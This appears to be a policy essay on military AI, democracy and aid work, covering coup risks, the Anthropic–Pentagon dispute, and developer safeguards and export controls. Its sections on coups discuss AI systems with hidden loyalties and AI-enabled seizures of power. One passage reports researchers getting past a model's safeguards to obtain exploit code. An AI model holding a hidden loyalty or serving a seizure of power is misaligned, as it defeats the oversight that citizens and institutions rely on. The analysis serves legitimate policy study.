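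In an interview reported by Manson and Chang, Amodei made the case for a democratic lead in military AI. He argued that being stronger deters wars and that military AI could help prevent a third world war and defend Taiwan against a Chinese invasion. If Russia and China could use AI to analyse all their intelligence and democracies could not, he said, democracies would be unable to defend themselves. He added that democracies should not use AI without limits or in ways that undermine their own values. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells its models to the American military, so it has an interest in the question, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. An invader that expects to lose has less reason to invade, and if democracies held back alone, they would leave the lead to someone else.

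The objection is that trying to secure such a lead could provoke the war it is meant to prevent. In the example, B fights because it expects a worse deal later and can't rely on A's promises, and these reasons apply whether or not A is a democracy. Lonergan explains that deterrence also requires reassurance, since a threat works only if the other side believes it will be left alone when it complies. AI systems that act very quickly, or that leaders can't easily call back, make this harder to believe.

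Open debates, a free press and a parliament that controls spending might make a democracy's promises more credible, because they make a secret plan to attack harder to hide. But rivals will also look at what democracies do. The United States had a large lead over Iran in military AI and used it to help start a war, and nine months later its government had still not published its own account of the school in Minab. The war is hard to reconcile with the claim that a democracy's strength by itself keeps the peace, though it doesn't show that AI caused the decision to attack.

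The two sides of this argument partly have different kinds of lead in mind. Suppose AI mainly helps the defender, so that A wins with probability 0.55 if it attacks and 0.65 if B does. If war causes each side a one-off loss of 0.1, A will accept any share above 0.45 and B will let A have up to 0.75. The bargaining range is then 0.30 wide, compared with 0.20 when who attacks makes no difference. Weisiger expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defences even harder to break. Better air defence for Taiwan or mine detection for Ukraine could therefore make an invasion less attractive without threatening an opponent's survival.

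A race to find every missile submarine, or to gain an overwhelming lead before anyone can respond, threatens nuclear deterrence. The case for democracies leading in military AI is much stronger for defence than for the ability to disarm a rival, although many systems serve both purposes. Software that spots an invasion fleet can also help plan a first strike, and a worried rival will probably prepare for the strike.

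## How could military and security AI weaken democracy?

A ruler who wants to use force at home needs soldiers to carry out the order, police to make the arrests and officials to do the paperwork. Any of them can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. Even dictators depend on such people, so this check on power can still work where courts and elections have failed. AI that does their work could remove the check, because the ruler would no longer need their cooperation.

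Suppose an unlawful order to close a parliament has to pass through 20 commanders, each with an 80 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 1 per cent (0.8²⁰). If machines that always obey replace 15 of them, the chance rises to about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). In practice, commanders' decisions also depend on what they expect the others to do. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The five remaining commanders would know that the machines would obey regardless, so refusing would seem more dangerous and less useful. The chance that all five obey could therefore be well above 33 per cent.

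But the human check often fails. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all carried out by human forces. Machines that reliably followed the law might have stopped some of them. Much therefore depends on whether the machines follow the law or the leader when a leader gives an illegal order.

### Three things that could make a coup easier

Forethought, a research organisation, identifies three factors that raise the risk of one person or a small group using AI to seize control of a state.

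Military and security AI could weaken democracy most directly if an army or ministry replaced people with AI systems that openly put one leader's orders first. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, since lawyers, legislators and the press would push for systems that obey the law. But a head of state already has legitimate authority over the army, and a war or disaster could rush the decision. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, engineers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first.

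An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve an institution while serving someone else. Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing. It expects this to get easier as AI takes over the work of building AI, because fewer people would be in a position to notice.

Exclusive access gives a few people abilities in planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking that nobody else can match. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a mild example. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities, and offered it for defensive work. Anthropic briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use the model, and later gave government partners access. For a time one company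 decided who could have it, though nothing in the order suggests that anyone misused it.

| Risk factor | Who is best placed to exploit it | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | Heads of state, military chiefs | AI replaces many people in the army or government |
| Hidden loyalty | Leaders of an AI company | The state relies on AI that outsiders can't fully check |
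| Exclusive access | Company leaders, senior officials | One project gets far ahead, or a few people control its best systems |

The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and eventually on robots that can replace soldiers. Forethought considered these capabilities far beyond the systems of April 2025 but plausible within five to ten years. The argument applies whether or not the state is a democracy, and even if several companies lead in AI, although the danger would be much greater if only one did. It also applies if engineers succeed in controlling AI, because the person directing the systems could be a general.

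### Reasons to doubt it

Using force still requires people and physical control. Drones need batteries, spare parts and somewhere to land, and a government that has seized the capital still has to keep the power on. Some of Forethought's scenarios remove this dependence on people by assuming that AI can also do the physical work, which is a much stronger assumption than capable software. With partial automation, the ruler would depend on mechanics and electricians instead of infantry. A soldier's refusal to fire takes effect immediately, while a strike by mechanics may take days to ground a fleet. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out, so a strike might come too late to prevent the seizure of power but still make it hard to govern afterwards.

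Courts and rival agencies can also resist. If a navy, a national police force and a state government buy AI from different companies, a hidden loyalty in one company's AI wouldn't compromise all three. This protection is strongest while several companies have similarly capable AI. Courts are in a weaker position, because a ruling has effect only if the people or machines with weapons obey it.

Leaders can use the fear of a coup to justify seizing control themselves. A president could take over an AI company's models on the grounds that its chief executive might seize power. An executive could refuse inspection on the grounds that the president might abuse what the inspectors learn. Forethought recognizes part of this problem. It wants more government oversight of AI companies but warns against merging them into one national project. It calls the risk of a coup "alarmingly high", but it relies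 on reasoning and hypothetical scenarios, which can't supply a reliable probability. Since nobody can measure the danger, leaders can use it to justify almost any precaution, so it matters whether a precaution spreads control or concentrates it in one office.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

Democracy can also weaken without a coup. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. Suppose it takes ten officers to follow one person around the clock, so a force of 1,000 can follow 100 people. If AI does the watching and an officer spends ten minutes a day on each person's results, the same force can follow 48,000. The law hasn't changed, but it was written when the cost of officers limited how many people could be followed. A government could then investigate every opponent for minor offences and ignore its friends, without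 breaking any rule on surveillance.

A crisis makes it easier to start such a system. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency that lasted almost two years, and when it ended, a new law made several emergency powers permanent. The American government started collecting phone records in bulk after the attacks of September 2001 and continued until 2015. By the time the danger fades, an agency has built its routine around the system, and a politician who switches it off will be blamed for the next attack.

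Governments could also turn aid and early-warning systems against protesters. Phone data that show where families went after an earthquake can also show who went to a demonstration, unless the records are truly anonymous. If an interior ministry's software groups the protests and battles in conflict event data together as "unrest", it will treat a march as something to prevent. Loaded wording swayed the language models that Muki and Owolabi tested, so a ministry that always calls marchers "extremists" might cause more marches to be recorded as riots. Published cases of early-warning forecasts being used against protesters are hard to find, but a ministry would have little reason to publish them.

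The damage would also be hard to measure. If people stay home from a protest because they expect cameras to identify them, there are no arrests to count, and a forecast that the weekend would be calm turns out to be correct.

### What parliaments and courts can't see

Parliaments can't limit tools they don't know about, and citizens can rarely sue over surveillance that left no evidence. The US government collected American phone records in bulk for years before a leak in 2013 allowed the public to debate the practice.

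In September 2026 US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel to recommend how the country should keep its military advantage. Its leaders include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that three watchdog groups sued, arguing that the law requires such panels to hold public meetings, open their records and have a balanced membership. On 23 November a federal judge called the panel's work "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records. The Pentagon had said its promise to keep them was enough, but according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says*, the judge saw this as a request for trust without verification.

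The panel advises on technology and doesn't run surveillance, and the judge hasn't yet ruled on whether it broke the law. But the case shows how much oversight depends on outsiders who know enough to sue. Defense Daily also reports that President Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their work, and to coordinate with the White House on those requests. That may make it harder for Congress to learn things for itself. The Pentagon's unpublished report on the school in Minab is another example of how long a military can keep its findings from voters.

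### Two limits the Pentagon would not accept

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about weapons that fight without soldiers and surveillance that needs few officers. The California court's order describes how it began. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor enforce them technically. With the limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

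In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted to keep the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts.

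The two sides met on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use a law on defence production to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February.

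The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Claude was still in use inside Maven when the United States attacked Iran the following day.

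The Pentagon formalized the designation on 3 March under two laws. On the morning of 4 March, its technology chief, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the official letter the same day and sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law.

### Why two courts disagreed

In April the court in Washington refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. It weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

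On 27 August, the California judge ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, and that its whole case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The government later backed away from this claim, because Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The label stayed in force under the second law. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports that Michael confirmed this publicly a week later.

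On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld that second label by two votes to one. Its opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), depends on a different definition of risk.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
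| Was the label lawful? | No | Yes |
| Result | The label under the first law and the ban on all business with Anthropic fall | The Pentagon can remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

The law in the Washington case covers anyone who may "sabotage" a product, add unwanted functions "maliciously" or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Anthropic argued that the first two terms show Congress had people with bad intentions in mind. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority disagreed, replying that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive and that training a model to decline certain tasks counts as manipulation. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but they considered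 intentions irrelevant.

The courts also read the same events differently. The majority in Washington stressed that Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once. The California order describes one such case, in which a health agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The majority also relied on a disagreement about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. In the California record, this amounts to a question that an Anthropic executive asked a contractor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. These details make the fear of sabotage look weaker, but they do less to reassure a commander who needs to know in advance that a tool will work.

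The Washington ruling could matter well beyond this company. Forethought wants military AI to sometimes refuse orders, even when a leader insists they are legal, because the AI would be replacing soldiers who would have refused them. On the majority's reading, a supplier that trains a model to refuse in this way without the Pentagon's agreement has arguably created a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon could still ask for models that refuse unlawful orders, but it would then be designing the check on its own conduct.

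Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that potentially covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have decided yet.

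### Who should set the limits?

The government's best argument is about accountability. If a company can forbid an operation that the law allows, part of the country's defence policy is set by executives whom voters didn't choose and can't remove, as they can a president or members of Congress. The government also has a practical argument. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits, which would be unworkable in combat. Forethought's worry about hidden loyalties also supports the government's case, since a state should be wary of relying on a model whose values a private company has chosen and whose workings nobody fully understands.

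Michael made a broader case on television in November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that Anthropic forbids using its software for battlefield management and weapons development, and that the Pentagon's suppliers are weapons developers. If he is right, the supply chain risk label would make more sense. But the court records describe only two limits that Anthropic insisted on in the negotiations, and neither is that broad.

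Anthropic's best argument is that declining to sell something is different from commanding an army. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The maker of a model may also know better than its customer where it fails. And "all lawful uses" is a weaker limit than it sounds. The executive branch usually decides first what is lawful, often in secret, and a court may consider the question years later or never. Law can also lag behind technology, as the jump from 100 people under surveillance to 48,000 illustrates. If a soldier may refuse to take part in a violation of rights, it is hard to see why a company must help. (Anthropic has a commercial interest in its reputation for safety, though it says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.)

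I think the company's right to refuse is the stronger claim, but it protects democracy much less than the soldier's does. A coup needs many people to cooperate, while a government that wants an AI system needs only one willing supplier. If each of four suppliers independently has a 50 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all four refuse is about 6 per cent. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A refusal can still force a public argument, as Anthropic's did, which matters a lot when the alternative is a secret contract. But punishing a refusal makes further refusals less likely. If fear of a blacklist cuts each supplier's chance of refusing to 20 per cent, the chance that all four refuse falls below 0.2 per cent.

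The two positions are closer than the insults suggest. The California judge accepted that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers, and Anthropic never disputed this. The accountability argument also supports limits set by Congress more than it supports Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule, which came from a memo and not from a vote. If Congress wrote the limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law, a company's terms of service would matter much less.

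Neither side represented people outside the United States. The surveillance limit Anthropic defended covers Americans, and its terms allowed agencies to analyse foreign intelligence. An Anthropic victory on that point would not protect a family in a refugee camp or a protester in a country that buys the same technology.

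## Which safeguards would keep the benefits and limit the dangers?

Refugees can't vote out the minister or fire the chief executive who sets the rules for an AI system. They usually can't sue the UN agency that uses it either, because UN agencies have immunity from national courts. Their protection therefore depends on the agency's own rules, its donors, the company that supplies the model, and agreements between governments.

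### What an aid agency can do

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Main cost | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on local data before use | Errors in languages or groups that the developer never tested | Weeks of staff time in each country | Yes, the IRC did so for six months in four countries |
| Collecting less data | Leaks, or a hostile government getting the list | Duplicates are harder to find | Yes, the Red Cross has a policy of keeping fingerprints on cards that recipients hold |
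| Appeal to a person, with a deadline | Weeks without food after a wrong rejection | Clerks, and some extra rations | Partly, since WFP staff check matches |
| A second supplier | A sudden loss of service, or a supplier that dictates terms | Paying for and testing two systems | Hardly, and WFP had no clear plan for leaving Palantir's software in 2025 |
| A right to switch the tool off | A faulty tool that keeps running | Keeping the older method in working order | Yes, WFP suspended its Gaza app after the hack |

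An agency's leaders can require all five safeguards, and donors can refuse to fund tools that lack them. Neither has much incentive to do so when money is short, because the safeguards add to this year's costs and the people harmed without them have little influence. As Annan points out, people in crisis have the least power to refuse a technology or contest its errors. The IRC publishes its test results, including failures, so that other agencies don't have to repeat them.

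Local testing takes less work than it sounds. If a tool gives a dangerous answer 1 per cent of the time, it has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 test questions without giving one. So 300 safe answers in a row are fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent. Testing five languages takes 1,500 answers. At five minutes each, that is 125 hours, or about three weeks' work for one person.

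An appeal deadline needs a default outcome that applies if staff miss it. In the earlier example, a program flagged 650 records, of which 450 were duplicates and 200 belonged to real people. Suppose everyone appeals, and anyone still waiting after two days gets food until a clerk decides. If clerks take 30 days, the default spares the 200 people a combined 5,600 days without food, but it also gives 12,600 second rations to the holders of the duplicates. The agency could avoid that waste by assigning 14 clerks, who could decide all the appeals within two days at 20 minutes each.

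Collecting less data involves a harder choice. If an agency stores each person's fingerprint only on that person's card, it can still check that the card belongs to whoever presents it, and hackers who break into the agency's systems can't steal the fingerprints. But without a central list of fingerprints, the agency can't tell whether someone has registered twice under different names. Where a hostile army or government might get the list, avoiding that risk is worth handing out a few extra rations.

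### What developers can enforce

A developer can block requests that pass through its own servers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company does this for Fable 5, a frontier model released in June 2026. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, check each conversation for signs of a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who gets slightly past the filter still can't reach anything dangerous. Blocked requests go to an older model.

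The filter also hinders honest users. An engineer who wants to find security holes in an aid agency's registration app before hackers do would probably trigger it. Anthropic partly addresses this problem through Project Glasswing, which gives trusted partners Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for defensive work. A similar scheme could give aid agencies and mediation bodies secure access at a lower price, and fewer refusals when they ask about weapons in a ceasefire text. The developer would have to vet every applicant, since an armed group could pose as a charity.

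When a model runs on a military network, as in the Pentagon dispute, developers have much less control over it and can't see whether the customer follows the contract. Usage rules are even weaker for models that anyone can download, because nobody monitors the requests.

Developers could also test their models on conflict tasks and publish the results. Outside groups such as IFIT and CSIS have run the tests described so far. Anthropic has promised US officials early access to test models that advance national security abilities, but has made no such promise about the advice its models give mediators. A useful test would check whether the model asks about danger before it advises someone to meet a militia, and how often it recommends a nuclear threat when a deadline approaches. Large buyers such as the UN could require the results before signing a contract. Someone outside the company should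 keep part of the test secret, or developers may train their models to pass it.

### Rules for armies

The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) in 2023. Its members include Payne, who ran the nuclear games, and Horowitz, who studies automation bias. The commission's *Responsible by Design* (2025) covers planning and targeting software as well as autonomous weapons, and proposes red lines on AI in nuclear decisions. Its main idea is that engineers should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start. Palantir, by contrast, added its check for reasons to disqualify a target only after the strike on the school in Minab. The commission's advice is not binding, so a defence ministry would have to write it into its own contracts.

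The UN General Assembly has voted on military AI several times, but its resolutions aren't binding either. In December 2025 it called for talks by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. It now objected that the resolution might lead towards global governance of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The talks took place in Geneva in June 2026 and were the first of their kind under the UN, as Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

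A second resolution called for human control over the command and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, although the last three have pledged to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. The resolution goes further than those pledges because it covers the systems that leaders rely on as well as the decision itself.

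Efforts to regulate autonomous weapons have advanced furthest. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate rules on them. But the negotiations take place under a weapons convention that works by consensus, so a few states can hold up the rest. At the convention's November conference, governments gave experts two years to write an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

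The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects nobody can predict, and restricts all others. In a June paper, the ICRC (2026) points out that governments banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely, which shows that an early ban is possible. But armies lost little by giving up those lasers, whereas they expect autonomous drones to be very useful. The proposed treaty would also probably not have covered the strike on Minab, where software recommended the target and a person approved it.

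The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If someone later uses such a system for humanitarian work, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells similar software to an army and an aid agency can therefore be subject to the Act only for the software it sells to the agency. A UN agency's immunity would probably protect it from fines under the Act, but not its supplier.

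Any treaty on military AI also needs a way to detect violations. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a treaty that banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for AI models, and the same model can plan both aid deliveries and air strikes. Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits. For example, two navies could tell each other how they test their autonomous ships. Such measures take little effort to adopt, but states can easily break them.

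### Nineteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent it a letter ordering it to cut off access to the models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the department can impose export controls by letter immediately and without public consultation. It had done so to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

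The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the method could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that every other model it tested could write the same code. The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

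Such an order is dangerous for an aid agency because it takes effect so suddenly. Suppose a service like Signpost gets 1,000 questions a day and has just enough staff to answer them with AI. If AI makes them 70 per cent faster, as Signpost's staff estimated, the same people can answer only about 590 a day without it. After 19 days, about 7,800 questions would be unanswered. Even if Anthropic had been able to check passports, most of WFP's staff would have lost access because they aren't American.

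The June order probably did little harm to aid work. Few agencies could have depended on models that were three days old, and Anthropic's other models kept working, as the technology blog ypyl (2026) noted in *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access Following US Export Control Directive*. The order also didn't affect WFP's main planning tools, which don't rely on a language model. An order against a model that agencies had used for a year would do much more damage.

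A second American supplier would help if the first went bankrupt or raised its prices, but it would protect less against US government restrictions. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. That limit lasted about two weeks, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) says the message to the rest of the world is not to build its future on American AI.

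### A backup that nobody can withdraw

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. An agency that keeps a copy on its own computers can still use it if a company or government later decides to withdraw access, and its case files stay on those computers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once they publish the weights. That makes these models a good backup for an aid agency, but it also means nobody can take them away from an attacker.

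Size is the main practical problem. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed, so it needs a server with several expensive chips. One with seven billion takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. Small models can do narrow jobs well after extra training, as Muki and Owolabi's did in sorting conflict events. They would be a poor substitute for a frontier model in drafting Somali-language advice for a frightened family.

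An agency could keep a small model in each field office to sort messages, and share a server with other agencies for harder work. The agency has to test the backup beforehand on the same 300 questions, because instructions written for one model can produce bad answers from another. The most sensitive cases should go to people, who need enough practice to manage without the tool.

### Who should have the strongest models?

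Wide access lets a small charity use the same model as a defence ministry, and prevents any one group from keeping the best systems to itself. It also gives them to hackers. Narrow access keeps out some of the hackers and most of the charities. Withdrawing a model is worthwhile when

*D*₁ − *D*₀ > *B*₁ − *B*₀

where *D*₁ is the damage attackers would do with the model and *D*₀ is the damage they would do with the best alternative. *B*₁ and *B*₀ are the benefits to everyone else with and without it.

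When good alternatives to a model exist, withdrawing it has less effect on both misuse and legitimate use. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, was one of the models that reproduced Fable 5's exploit code. If Anthropic's tests were sound, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to stop anyone from using that particular method. Honest users with ordinary tasks could also switch to another model. Deciding whether to withdraw a model is much harder when it is far ahead of its rivals, because both the danger and the benefit are then large.

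Giving defenders a head start can ease that choice. Suppose a new model can find 100 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access can fix five a day. After 19 days, only five flaws are left for attackers to exploit. But everyone with early access also gets a tool for breaking into other people's systems, so whoever decides who gets it holds considerable power. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes a hypothetical president who gives one party the newest models before an election and refuses them to the other.

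There is more agreement on this than the June dispute suggests. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism. The Center for American Progress accepts a temporary power of this kind if Congress adds public disclosure, review by judges and a right to overrule the president. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, also thinks review before release is reasonable. De Mooy wants the government to publish the level of ability that triggers a review, as it has long done for encryption strength, but keep the tests secret.

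The government has used the power without adopting these protections. Ten days before the Commerce Department's letter, an executive order of 2 June set up voluntary reviews and ruled out mandatory licensing. Officials reportedly finished the framework for these reviews in early August but didn't publish it, so aid agencies can't plan for its rules. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

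Other states are pushing for wider access. Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, reports in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) that in November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft against the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December. The draft calls for more access for developing countries but excludes military uses. Because one general-purpose model can serve both civilian and military purposes, the draft does not address the main reason for restricting access.

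### Shared forecasts or secret ones

Conflict forecasters also have to choose whether to make their forecasts public. ViEWS publishes its forecasts for anyone to check, while the American military built ICEWS for its own commanders. A secret service can draw on intercepted calls and spies, as the CIA and MI6 did before the invasion of Ukraine, but outsiders can't check how accurate its forecasts have been.

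A shared service could also make bargaining easier. In the earlier example, A put its chance of winning a war at 0.60 and B put A's chance at 0.35, too far apart for a deal. If a public forecast is 0.50 and each side moves 40 per cent of the way towards it, their estimates become 0.56 and 0.41, which are close enough. But if one side knows of a secret weapon, it will ignore the forecast and the gap will remain.

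Public forecasts can also help the wrong people, such as a militia that wants to know which towns others expect to fall. Publishing risks only for whole regions would reduce that danger, but aid workers would lose local detail they need. No one could force a government to use the service, but donors could fund it for far less than a single relief operation costs. ViEWS and WFP's HungerMap show that institutions can run open forecasting services. A version that uses frontier AI should run on at least two models, one of them open-weight, so that one government can't shut it down with a letter.

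Governments would still make secret forecasts, whatever the shared service published. But a parliament could require its intelligence agency to record, before each crisis, how far the agency's estimate differs from the public one and why. A committee with security clearance could use those records a year later to check which forecast was more accurate.
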